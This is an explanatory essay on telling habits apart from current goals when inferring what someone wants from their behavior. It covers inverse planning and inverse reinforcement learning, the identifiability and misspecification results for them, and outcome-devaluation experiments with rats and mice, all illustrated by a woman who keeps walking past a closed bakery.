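# Habits and the Inference of Goals from Observed Action

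## Why a repeated action need not reveal a current goal

People usually explain a person's actions by what that person wants. This works so often that psychologists have built formal models of it, and engineers have built software that infers people's preferences from their behavior. This explanation fails when someone keeps doing something after the reason for it is gone, and habits are the best-known example.

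Suppose a woman walks home from work by the longer of two streets. She started going that way to buy bread at a bakery on it. She still takes that street, although she knows the bakery has closed because she read the notice on the door.

Somebody who has watched her for months but never heard about the bakery will probably conclude that she likes the longer street or wants something on it. That could be true, but her walk has at least four possible explanations, and nobody could tell them apart just by watching her on an ordinary evening.

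### Four explanations of one walk

She may take the street because it serves a goal she has now, such as getting to a pharmacy or getting exercise. If so, she should stop taking it once it no longer serves that goal, and she should accept a substitute that serves it equally well. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a psychology paper on habit and motivation, gives the example of Tom, who drinks a beer after work because he wants to get drunk. Tom should be willing to have another drink that would get him just as drunk. Likewise, if she walks for the exercise, she should be content with any other walk of the same length.

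Or she may have a fact wrong. She knows about the bakery, although the observer doesn't know that she does, but she might mistakenly think the shorter street still has roadworks on it. In *Planning with Theory of Mind*, Ho, Saxe and Cushman describe an office worker called Harold who wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw the truck in the north lot that morning, and at noon he walks north, unaware that it has moved to the south lot. Harold's walk is good evidence of what he wants, but his information is out of date. A friend can correct this by getting him to look out of the south window. If the woman is in Harold's position, she will change streets as soon as someone tells her the roadworks are gone.

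Alternatively, she may have started taking the street for bread and come to enjoy its trees and neighbors over the months. An acquired liking like this is a present desire to do something for its own sake, which grew out of the action's former usefulness. The psychologist Gordon Allport thought that many adult motives outlive their origin in this way. In this case, an observer who says that she prefers the longer street is right. Learning about bakeries or shortcuts won't change her route. If she changes jobs, she may go out of her way to keep walking along the street, and if the city fells the trees, she may well stop.

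The remaining explanation is habit, a learned tendency to respond to a familiar cue regardless of the outcome's current value. When she reaches the corner, she turns as she always has, without wanting bread or exercise or particularly caring about the trees. Telling her that the bakery has closed won't change her route, because she already knows. But if she starts from a different office and never passes the corner, the habit should not be triggered, and she has no other reason to take the longer street.

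In *A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface*, Wood and Neal describe experiments in which researchers moved rats to a new starting point in a maze. Early in training, the rats still found the food. After extended training, they made the turns that would have been correct from the old starting point, and so missed the food.

Liking and habit are the hardest pair to separate, because a person acting from either would carry on after learning that the bakery has gone. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) met the same problem in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*. They showed people a map on which someone repeatedly takes the same route home, then opened a shortcut and asked which way the person would go. They conceded that people who predicted the old route might have been thinking of habit, but might equally have inferred a preference for that route or an emotional attachment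 to what is familiar.

### What makes an action a habit

According to Dolan and Dayan's review of the experimental work, *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), an action is goal-directed only if the person knows what it leads to and wants that result when choosing. Once the bakery closes, the woman no longer expects bread from the walk. Had it stayed open but she had gone off bread, she would expect the bread but not want it. A goal-directed walk should stop in both cases, while a habitual one should continue. Experimenters often test for this with outcome devaluation, in which they make the result of a trained action unwanted and see whether the action continues.

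Habits are triggered by context cues, which can be features of the place, the time or the preceding action. Wood and Neal also include particular people. Their example is someone who buys a newspaper every morning with a coffee. At first this person wants to read the news or waste some time. After enough mornings, seeing the barista or placing the order is enough to prompt the purchase, without any goal of reading the paper. Such cues also explain how a driver who means to drive to the grocery store can end up at work, because the familiar streets prompt the usual turns.

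Acting from habit differs from pursuing a goal without thinking about it. Someone with an unthinking goal to be healthy might skip dessert one day and take a walk the next, since either serves the goal, whereas a habit produces the same response every time. An observer who sees the woman sometimes take the longer street and sometimes cut through the park can therefore infer that she is more likely to be seeking fresh air than following a habit.

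Reinforcement learning, the theory of how people, animals and machines learn from reward, offers an account of the difference. Suppose the woman stops at the corner, remembers that the bakery has shut, considers the extra minutes the longer street would take and turns the other way. This is model-based control, in which she uses a mental model of the world to work out the consequences of each choice. In model-free control, she turns left because that action has a high cached value, a stored estimate of how good it has been to turn left at this corner. Bread helped to raise the estimate, but it contains no information about bread. *Putting desire on a budget*, a paper on dopamine, describes such values as inscrutable because the animal or person has no access to how they arose, and so cannot check them against what it wants today. Reading the notice on the bakery door therefore doesn't change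 the estimate, which falls only when she turns left and comes home without bread.

If the woman is acting on a cached value, each evening without bread should lower that value a little, and eventually she should start taking the shorter street. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) compares this model-free theory with an older theory of habit, which involves no stored value, only an association between a cue and a response that strengthens with repetition. On the older theory, each walk strengthens the habit even when there is no bread, so the habit could last a good deal longer.

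There is some evidence for both. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* reports that the more often people had made a choice, the more often they made it later, regardless of the reward it had brought, although reward had the larger effect. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* also reports a bias toward repetition that does not directly depend on past reward. So an observer can't tell from theory alone how long the woman will keep this up.

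### Why habits are worth having

While the bakery was open, the habit did her no harm, because thinking at the corner would have produced the same answer every evening. It also spared her the effort of planning. A planner has to consider what each choice leads to, then what each of those results leads to, which soon requires an unrealistic amount of attention and working memory. Dolan and Dayan describe model-free control as replacing computation with memory. Ho and colleagues observe that people can rely more on habit the more closely the present situation resembles earlier ones.

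Habits change slowly, which protects what a person has learned from being overturned by one odd experience. A woman who unlearned her route every time the baker took a week's holiday would be worse off. Gershman and colleagues therefore treat habit as a rational way to save mental effort by giving up some flexibility. A habit can still lead to an irrational action on a particular occasion, typically when someone knows about a change, such as the bakery's closure, but has not yet experienced its results.

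People mostly repeat what has worked, so a habit usually reflects what once rewarded them. Wood and Neal call habits "the residue of past goal pursuit", and they cite a meta-analysis of 33 studies in which the strength of people's habits correlated at 0.43 with how favorable their goals were toward the behavior. They add that some of this correlation may arise because people infer their goals from their habits. If a woman takes a longer street tonight out of habit, her walk is still decent evidence that the street once gave her something, but it is much weaker evidence about what she wants tonight.

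### Working backward from actions to wants

*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) describes inverse planning as inferring a goal from a plan, the reverse of what a planner does. An observer who reasons this way considers what the woman might want and favors the goals that would make her route sensible. Psychologists use inverse planning to model how people understand each other. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) assumed that agents tend to act rationally toward their goals within the constraints of their environment, and their *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) proposed a general framework. *AutoToM* (2025), a system that automates this kind of inference about beliefs and goals, also starts from the assumption that the agent acts rationally.

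Engineers infer goals from behavior using inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward function, a numerical description of what an agent supposedly wants. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes two uses for the method, acquiring skilled behavior from a demonstration and discovering what a natural system is optimizing. Driving shows why the first is useful. Abbeel and Ng point out in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is hard to write down exactly how a driver should trade one consideration against another, but an expert can simply demonstrate.

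Engineers have since worked on the woman's own problem. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes methods for learning people's hidden route preferences from hundreds of millions of recorded trajectories, and reports a 16–24% improvement in route quality worldwide. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) argues that recommender systems should model why a user acts, because this gives a richer understanding than predicting what the user will do next.

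Anyone who infers wants from actions has to assume something about how wants lead to actions, and habit complicates that relation. The assumption is misspecified if it doesn't match how people really choose. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider the most common assumptions in the field misspecified for humans, because the true relation between preference and behavior is much more complicated than any of them.

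### Habit mistaken for preference, and preference for habit

When a woman walks a longer route out of habit, an observer who assumes that every action serves a current goal will mistake her habit for a preference. He finds no reason for the longer walk on the map, so he wrongly concludes that she likes the street she takes.

How much this matters depends on what the inference is for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that if the aim is only to imitate someone, the inferred preferences need not match the person's real intentions, as long as they help with the imitation. They must match if the aim is to act on what the person wants. A program that assumes the woman loves the longer street can predict her route very well, but if it chooses her route on that assumption, it will keep sending her the long way for bread she can't buy.

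The opposite error is to mistake a goal for a habit. If she does love the trees, but the program has learned to discount repeated actions as routine, it will send her down the shorter street and she will miss the trees.

In *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, De Houwer (2019) explains why it is hard to establish that an action is a habit. A researcher has to show that no goal lies behind it, and nobody can observe the absence of a goal. The usual evidence is that people keep performing the action after the researcher has made its outcome less desirable. But the researcher may not have made the outcome undesirable enough, may have tested too few people to detect a difference, or may have changed the wrong outcome. For example, people who often eat popcorn at the cinema keep eating it when it is stale, while those who rarely eat it there stop. This looks like habit,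 but De Houwer suggests that the regulars may feel a trip to the cinema isn't complete without popcorn, in which case even stale popcorn gives them something they want. He offers this as a possibility to test. If further studies fail to support it, he thinks researchers should accept that the behavior is habitual rather than insist that some goal must lie behind it.

Some psychologists come close to insisting that habitual actions always serve a goal. *Associations do not energize behavior* summarizes a review in which Kruglanski and Szumowska examined claims of purposeless habit in animals and people and concluded that goals had driven the behavior. According to Melnikoff and colleagues, Hommel holds that people fall back on well-practiced actions because they have a broad goal of acting quickly and easily. He may be right, but this doesn't much help an observer infer a more specific goal.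 If the woman turns left to save herself the trouble of thinking, she has a goal, but it isn't to reach the street.

Someone who faces much the same choice as last week may also decide that thinking it through again isn't worth the effort, and repeat what she remembers deciding. This looks like habit to an observer because it makes her less sensitive to what the action is worth now. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* distinguishes the two because repeating a decision requires a memory of the earlier occasion, and patients with amnesia, who are severely impaired at forming such memories, can acquire habits normally. The woman at the corner may just be repeating a decision she made long ago, and if asked, she might remember that it was about bread.

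## What inverse planning infers from a habit

An observer who applies inverse planning to the woman's walk home will be almost certain by the end of the working week that she likes the longer street. He will have calculated correctly from a wrong assumption about how she chooses.

### From walks to wants

The observer needs a model of how someone with a given goal would act, and Bayes' rule to run the model backward. In the 2009 model of Baker and colleagues, each step costs the agent something in proportion to its length until the agent reaches its goal, so a sensible agent takes the shortest path. To allow for mistakes, they made the choice probabilistic:

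P(action | goal) is proportional to exp(β × value of the action)

The value is what the agent can expect to gain from the action, minus what it costs, if it has that goal. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. An agent with a high β nearly always does, while an agent with a β of zero chooses at random. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

P(goal | actions) is proportional to P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

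The last term, the prior, is how probable the observer thought the goal was before he saw anything.

Baker and colleagues compared this with human judgment by showing 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze toward one of three marked goals. They paused each animation partway and asked which goal the dot was heading for. Some mazes had a gap in the wall that offered a shortcut to one of the goals. When the dot went around the wall anyway, people thought it less likely to be heading for that goal, which is sound reasoning about a planner. Our observer reasons the same way about the shorter street.

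Suppose the shorter street takes 10 minutes, the longer one takes 14, and the observer sets β at 0.5 per minute. He considers two possibilities: the woman only wants to get home, or she also likes the longer street enough to make up for eight minutes of walking. He gives the second possibility a prior probability of 0.10.

If she only wants to get home, the longer street is four minutes worse. Multiplying by β gives 2, so she takes it with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12. If she likes the street, the eight minutes of pleasure make it four minutes better, and the probability is 0.88. One walk down the longer street is therefore about 7.4 times as probable if she likes it. The odds that she likes the street were 1 to 9 before the walk and are about 0.82 to 1 after it, a probability of 0.45. A second walk raises the probability to 0.86 and a third to 0.98. After five walks it is above 0.999.

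But she doesn't like the street; she walks it out of habit. By multiplying the likelihoods of the walks, the observer wrongly treats each one as a fresh decision in which she compared the two streets and preferred the longer one. If she is acting from habit, she makes no such comparison. Tuesday's walk has the same cause as Monday's, which is the months of walking that came before. He therefore learns little more from five walks than from one, and watching her for longer makes him more confident but no more accurate.

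A more rigid habit makes the error worse, because the observer infers a stronger desire the more automatic the woman's turn at the corner is. Someone whose liking was worth eight minutes should still take the shorter street on two or three evenings out of 20. If she never does, an observer who can adjust his estimate of her liking will raise it, since doubling it to 16 minutes makes 20 long walks in a row about 12 times as probable.

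*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the engineers' version, assumes that the observed behavior is optimal, which leaves no room for mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, gives the condition a reward must meet if it depends only on where the agent is. In every situation, the agent's action must lead, on average, to situations at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. A reward only for getting home quickly doesn't meet this condition, because it would make the woman's route a mistake. A large enough reward for being on the longer street does, and so does a reward of zero everywhere, since no action is then worse than any other.

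Economists arrived at the same formula for choice independently. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists usually assume the person chooses optimally, and that the choices look random only because the observer can't see all the information behind them. On this view, if the woman takes the longer street one evening, she might have an errand there. But if she takes it every evening, occasional errands are a poor explanation, and the model again points to a lasting taste.

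### Where a planner model puts a habit

The observer in Baker and colleagues' model treats every action as the product of model-based control. It can explain a woman's walk by what she wants, what she believes or how carelessly she chooses, and it has to explain a habit in one of these ways.

He may explain it as a liking, as in the calculation above, or more generally as some reward on the longer street. Baker and colleagues also tried a version of their model in which the agent can have a subgoal on the way to its final goal. An observer using it would conclude that the woman stops for something on the longer street, as she did until the bakery closed. Another version, which lets the agent change its goal along the way, best predicted people's judgments in their first experiment. It doesn't help much here, because the woman would have to change her goal at the same corner every evening.

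*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates inverse planning with the example of Alice, who walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. The observer infers that she knows the Mexican truck is there and prefers it. The observer would infer the same if Alice went there only out of habit.

Chen and colleagues studied a different gap in the model that produces the same sort of error. Suppose Alice and Bob eat from the same dishes. A standard model can explain this only by their appetites, so it infers that each wanted to try several things and that sharing was an efficient way to do so. Most people would also conclude that the two are close. Chen and colleagues added a penalty for the discomfort of sharing food this way, which is lower between people who are close, and their model could then infer the relationship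 from the meal. Without this penalty, the model could only attribute the effects of closeness to appetite. A model without habit likewise has to attribute the woman's habit to something else, and a liking is the obvious candidate.

A false belief would explain her habit just as well. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for inferring goals and beliefs together. The agent chooses as if its beliefs were true, and revises them as it sees more. Suppose the woman wrongly thinks that roadworks add eight minutes to the shorter street. She then compares 18 minutes with 14, and takes the longer street with probability 0.88, exactly as she would if she liked it. The observer therefore can't tell the two explanations apart, however many walks he sees. If he initially gave the liking a probability of 0.10 and the false belief 0.05, after five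 walks he will give them about two-thirds and one-third.

To tell them apart, he has to find out what she has seen. Suppose he learns that she looked down the shorter street yesterday and saw no roadworks. That rules out the false belief. Since his model doesn't include habit, nearly all of the probability then goes to the liking, so he becomes more confident in the wrong explanation.

The remaining option is a lower β, which means she chooses carelessly. In the simplest model of Baker and colleagues, where the agent has one fixed goal, this is the only way to explain a detour. They note that a low β fits most paths moderately well but none closely. It fits a habit particularly badly. Lowering β brings the probability of each route closer to one half, so a route the woman doesn't like can never have a probability above one half. Even if she chose at random, five long walks in a row would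 have a probability of about 0.03, compared with 0.53 if she liked the street. For 20 in a row, the figures are about one in a million and 0.08.

Random errors vary from one occasion to the next. If someone wasn't paying attention to her route, we would expect her to take the longer street on some evenings and the shorter one on others. We would also expect mistakes elsewhere, such as walking past her own front door. A habit produces the same error at the same corner each time, without causing errors on the rest of the walk.

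In an experiment by Ying and colleagues, people played a treasure-hunt game in which they could pay to watch another player before moving themselves. They tended to watch for slightly longer than the model predicted. The researchers suggest that they wanted to see another step or two in case the other player's last move was a mistake. Watching longer is a good way to rule out a random slip, but it would not rule out a habit, because the next step would be in the same direction.

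### Why behavior alone cannot separate wants from ways of choosing

An observer who doesn't assume that the woman chooses well has to infer both how she chooses and what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone isn't enough to do this. In their terms, an agent's way of choosing is its planner. A planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. The observer sees only the policy, and has to infer the planner and the reward function from it.

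Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the woman's policy perfectly, so watching her longer would teach him nothing. Even then, every possible reward function is consistent with what he has seen, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and returns the observed policy. Since the observer can't rule out any reward function, a program that acts for the woman risks serving her badly. Whatever the program does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

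The paper describes some peculiar pairs of planner and reward that fit any behavior. Applied to the woman, they look like this:

- She wants nothing at all, and does what she does regardless.
- She wants each thing she does for its own sake, and always does what she most wants at that moment.
- She dislikes everything she does, and always picks what she likes least.

A woman who wants nothing and turns anyway is an extreme case of habit. If she instead wants every action for its own sake, she has an acquired liking for everything she does. The theorem therefore includes an exaggerated form of the problem of telling a habit from a liking. Her behavior also doesn't rule out that she always does what she likes least, though nobody would seriously believe that.

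Armstrong and Mindermann show why choosing the simplest explanation does not identify the right planner and reward when several pairs fit equally well. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A very short program can turn any pair that fits into the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A very short program can also turn the policy into each of the peculiar pairs, for instance by assigning a reward of one point to whatever the woman does and zero to anything else. The peculiar pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

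A sensible friend of the woman would say that she wants to get home, dislikes unnecessary walking and turns at this corner out of habit. A preference for simplicity favors the peculiar explanations over the friend's, which is longer because it has to specify which of her actions are habits, how strong they are and what she would otherwise have done. A preference for simplicity also can't distinguish the friend's explanation from one in which she wants the opposite and chooses as badly as she can, because reversing both the planner and the reward takes very little extra code.

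The proof that the peculiar pairs are simple assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could always invent a language in which the friend's account is short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that sensible accounts are more complex, because such accounts need a lot of detail and people often disagree about what is rational. But they only need to show that simplicity won't pick out the sensible account, and the mirror image is enough to show that.

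They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want or how they tend to go wrong, and that he can't get these from the behavior itself. Suppose the woman moves to another office and takes the direct way home from there. This looks like good evidence of habit, since she no longer passes the corner. It is also consistent with her liking the longer street only on days when she sets out from the old office. Hardly anyone would believe that, because people's tastes in streets don't normally work that way. The observer knows this about people in general and couldn't have learned it from her walks. Experiments that separate habits from goals are informative because researchers bring such assumptions to them.

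### Which wrong assumptions do little harm

A model of choice can be wrong and still lead to the right reward. Skalse and Abate worked out when this happens for the standard models. In one part of their first analysis, an inferred reward counts as right if it makes the same behavior best as the true reward does. By that standard, an observer who assumes the exponential rule used above can still infer the right reward when the agent deviates from the rule in almost any way, provided that the agent takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. If the observer instead assumes that the agent never makes mistakes, any departure from that assumption can mislead him.

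A habit breaks the condition when it makes a worse action the most frequent one. Suppose the woman's habit is weak and she takes the longer street on two evenings in five. An observer with a β of 0.5 will infer that the longer street is only 0.8 minutes worse for her, when it is four minutes worse. He wrongly attributes to her a liking for that street worth 3.2 minutes, but he still ranks the two streets correctly. If she takes the longer street on 19 evenings out of 20, he will infer that it is 5.9 minutes better for her, which implies a liking worth 9.9 minutes, and he will rank the streets in the wrong order.

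Getting β wrong does little harm, because it rescales all the inferred values by the same factor and so doesn't change their order. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same fact. If an expert acts more or less randomly than the learner assumes, the expert behaves like one with a rescaled reward, as long as the rescaled reward stays within the range the learner allows. In the bakery example, a different β changes how quickly the observer becomes convinced of the liking, but any β above zero will eventually convince him.

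The same paper also covers experts who are slightly mistaken about the objective. It shows that if some reward close to the true one would explain what the expert does, the learned reward works in new settings about as well as the expert's own behavior would. This doesn't help with the woman, because the reward that explains her walks is far from her own, and a program that did as well as she does would still take her down the longer street. The result doesn't cover an expert who never varies, such as someone with a completely rigid habit, because the method needs some randomness to identify the reward.

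Inverse planning is much less robust to mistakes about what actions lead to or how heavily the agent discounts later rewards. Skalse and Abate's first analysis showed that any such mistake removes the guarantee of finding the best behavior, although they presumed that a small mistake would usually lead to a similar reward. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from zero, when they rank all policies the same way, to one, when they rank them in opposite ways. It proves that however small the mistake is, the distance between the inferred and true rewards is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, the point at which two rewards have little to do with each other.

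This matters for the woman's habit, which formed when there was bread on the longer street. An observer who knows only the street as it is today is trying to explain her turn by the wrong consequences.

The 2024 paper also considers small differences in behavior. Suppose one person prefers the longer street by a second and another prefers the shorter one by a second. With β at 0.5 per minute, the first takes the longer street on 50.2% of evenings and the second on 49.8%. In practice nobody could tell them apart, yet they rank the streets in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises for any model in which behavior changes smoothly with reward, if the observer allows a wide enough range of rewards. So a very weak habit is enough to reverse what an observer infers about someone who is nearly indifferent, while it takes a much stronger one to do so for the woman, who loses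 four minutes by going the long way.

These results describe the worst case across a very large set of possible rewards, and an observer often has a narrower question. If he only wants to know how much the woman likes the longer street, a one-minute error about how long it takes will put his estimate of her liking off by one minute. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is not excluded. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which inaccurate models of choice caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors were smaller when the models were more accurate. That is a reason to include habit in the model, even if nobody describes it perfectly.

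### When the inference still succeeds

Suppose that when the bakery was open, the bread was worth eight minutes of walking to the woman. If she had thought about it every evening, she would have taken the longer street with probability 0.88. If those walks became a habit, she would still go the same way. An observer who infers from her walk that something on the longer street is worth about eight minutes to her is right, even if she never thinks about bread at the corner.

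Habit might make her more regular than planning would. If she takes the longer street on 19 evenings out of 20, the observer will overestimate its attraction at 9.9 minutes. But he will still rank the streets correctly, because the street she takes more often is also the better one for her. This meets Skalse and Abate's condition.

The inference therefore succeeds if reward formed the habit and neither the world nor the woman's desires have changed since. It fails once the bakery closes or she stops wanting bread. It could also be wrong from the start, because if she happened to take the longer street a few times and repetition alone made it a habit, she may never have gained anything from it.

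Even if nothing changes, a habit that usually serves a person's goal can fail to serve it on a particular day. Suppose the bakery had always closed on Mondays, but the woman still walked past it then because the corner looks the same every day. An observer who watched her all week would correctly conclude that the longer street was usually worth it to her. An observer who watched her only on Mondays would have to make up some other reason for her route.

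## Outcome-devaluation experiments with animals

A rat pressing a lever for food poses the same problem as the woman on the longer street. Anyone watching will say it wants the food, and will usually be right. With a rat, though, an experimenter can control everything the animal learns about the lever, make the food repulsive, and then see whether the animal keeps pressing.

### From training to the extinction test

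A hungry rat in a Skinner box, a small chamber with a lever and a food tray called the magazine, learns that pressing the lever brings food pellets. The experimenter then devalues the pellets while the rat has no access to the lever. One way is to let the rat eat some pellets and then inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few such pairings, the rat avoids the pellets. Another way is to let the rat eat its fill of pellets just before the test. Finally, the rat returns to the lever for an extinction test, in which pressing the lever brings no food.

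The lever has to be absent during the second step because a rat that pressed, ate and fell ill could learn to avoid the lever itself. The test is run in extinction for the same reason. If pellets still arrived, every press would have a nasty result, and even a rat that had never learned what the lever produced would soon stop pressing. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately: the lever produces these pellets, and these pellets are now disgusting.

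Illness might also make a rat press less in general. To rule this out, Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two foods, one that they earned by pressing a lever and one that they got regardless of what they did. They then created an aversion to the earned food in one group and to the free food in the other. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less in the extinction test than the others. This happened whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately within each session, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats must have known which food the lever produced. If reward had only strengthened the act of pressing, as an older theory held, both groups should have pressed about equally.

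A rat that presses the lever as much after devaluation as before may be acting from habit, or it may still want the food, so experimenters check that the devaluation worked. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports two checks on rats that had received amphetamine. During the extinction test, rats with an aversion to the food visited the magazine about half as often as before, while control rats visited it 1.4 times as often as before. When the lever produced food again, the rats with the aversion also pressed less than the controls.

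*Reward-Related Behavioral Paradigms for Addiction Research in the Mouse* describes a harder case, a strain of mice that did not press or visit the magazine less after devaluation. The researchers confirmed that the aversion still affected their eating, so the mice had not lost it.

Even a rat with a real aversion to a food may not immediately press a lever less for it. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which thirsty rats fell ill a single time after drinking sucrose. Only the rats that tasted the sucrose again before the test pressed less for it. Balleine and Dickinson concluded that a rat has to taste the food again to learn that it now dislikes it. Rescorla, however, found that rats pressed less even without tasting the food again.

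Balleine and colleagues suggest that this depends on how close the action is to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pressing a lever and pulling a chain, to get sucrose. Half received lithium chloride immediately after a session with sucrose, and the other half six hours later, too late to cause an aversion. In an extinction test the next day, the rats treated immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, rats did perform the first action less often after tasting the sucrose again. An experimenter who skipped this step could easily conclude that a rat was acting out of habit when it hadn't yet learned that it disliked sucrose.

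### Why a cached value survives devaluation

Suppose a pellet is worth 1 to a hungry rat, and each press moves the cached value of pressing a tenth of the way toward the value of what the rat receives. Starting from zero, the cached value is 0.10 after one rewarded press, 0.65 after 10 and 0.99 after 40. The experimenter then makes the pellets worth −1. The rat cannot press the lever while this happens, so the cached value of pressing stays at 0.99. A rat that plans would instead multiply the probability that a press brings a pellet, here 1, by the pellet's current value. The result is −1, so it should stop pressing immediately.

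In the extinction test, presses produce no pellets, and the cached value falls by a tenth with each press. After seven presses it is still 0.47. If the lever produced the disgusting pellets, the cached value would be below zero by then. A rat acting on cached values should therefore keep pressing for some time in extinction but stop quickly once pellets return.

In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to press a different lever for sucrose pellets in response to each of two cues. In extinction, when presses earned no pellets, rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as rats without one and chose the correct lever just as reliably. When presses earned pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less.

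Cached values can't be the whole explanation, however. Devaluation wouldn't have changed the rat's cached value after 10 presses either, so a rat with only cached values would be insensitive to devaluation however little it had been trained. Adams and Dickinson's rats were sensitive to it. A theory of habit therefore has to explain why an animal that can plan stops planning.

### What makes an action habitual

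Longer training is the best-known cause of insensitivity to devaluation. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Christopher Adams, published in 1982, in which animals with only modest training pressed less after devaluation. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, credit Adams with discovering that overtraining removes this effect, and cite a long series of replications. An overtrained rat keeps pressing for the pellets, though Bouton (2021) points out in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that it would reject them if someone offered them. An observer using inverse planning would confidently conclude that the rat wanted the pellets.

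Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, compared shorter and longer training in 27 mice. They held the mice's heads still so that future experiments could follow individual brain cells. The mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After initial training, one group spent two days and the other seven on a schedule that rewarded the first press after a varying interval, averaging 30 seconds.

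Before one test, the mice had 45 minutes to drink as much as they liked of the flavor they had been earning. Before another, they had the other flavor instead, to control for fullness in general. Mice with two days of training pressed significantly less after drinking the flavor they had been earning, while mice with seven days showed no significant difference.

Manusky and colleagues then reversed the rule, so that a drink arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed the lever, which restarted the 20-second wait. The mice with seven days of training pressed more than the others and so got fewer drinks. They still pressed more the next day in a test without drinks.

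Habits also tend to develop sooner when rewards follow an interval schedule rather than a ratio schedule. On a ratio schedule, the amount of food depends on how many times the animal presses. If one press in ten delivers a pellet, a rat that goes from 10 presses a minute to 20 gets two pellets a minute instead of one. On an interval schedule like the one for the mice, the same increase gets it only about 1.8 pellets a minute instead of 1.7, because pressing faster doesn't shorten the interval.

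Dickinson explained both effects by proposing that an action stays goal-directed as long as the animal experiences that pressing more or less changes how much reward it gets. Interval schedules make this connection weak from the start. Long training hides it, because an animal that always presses at about the same rate never sees what another rate would bring. On this view, habits form when the animal loses that experience, and the amount of training matters only because it contributes to the loss.

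A choice between two foods can keep behavior goal-directed. In *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, Colwill and Rescorla (1985) reported this result for rats trained to perform two actions, each for a different food. In an experiment by Kosaki and Dickinson, which Keramati and colleagues describe, rats could press either of two levers at any time, one for pellets and the other for sucrose, and they worked equally hard for both. After extensive training, rats with an aversion to one of the foods still shifted away from its lever as soon as the extinction test began. Dickinson's account can explain this, because a rat that switches between the levers keeps finding that while it presses one, it doesn't get the food from the other.

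Training with two rewards doesn't always prevent a habit. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, mice had two levers that produced different rewards. Only the mice with short training pressed less for the devalued reward. After long training, devaluation didn't affect lever pressing, but it still affected licking and visits to check the magazine. The same mouse could therefore press the lever out of habit and then check the magazine because it wanted the drink.

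Bouton describes experiments that are harder to explain with Dickinson's account. He and his colleagues rewarded rats' presses only while a tone was on. Each tone lasted 30 seconds and the average interval before a reward was also 30 seconds, so about half of the tones brought no reward. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats were still sensitive to devaluation, although about 360 had created a habit in rats that could press throughout a session. When every tone brought a reward and the total number of rewards stayed the same, the rats became insensitive. In both cases the rats pressed and ate mostly during the tones, so they kept experiencing a connection between pressing and food.

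Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing when a cue reliably predicts the reward, and that this lets the action become a habit. He found the same difference between reliable and unreliable cues with six-second tones, but not when the cue was the lever itself sliding into the box. Rats then formed habits whether or not every appearance of the lever brought food. He thinks the lever may be a more noticeable cue, but says he doesn't fully understand why the results differed.

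### When overtraining doesn't produce a habit

*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many studies have failed to find habits after extensive training. Colwill and Rescorla's rats are the classic example. A procedure that produces habits can also fail to do so under slightly different conditions. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats working for sucrose became insensitive to devaluation but rats working for grain pellets didn't, although both groups had pressed at similar rates during training. Each group had only five rats, so the difference could be due to the food or to chance.

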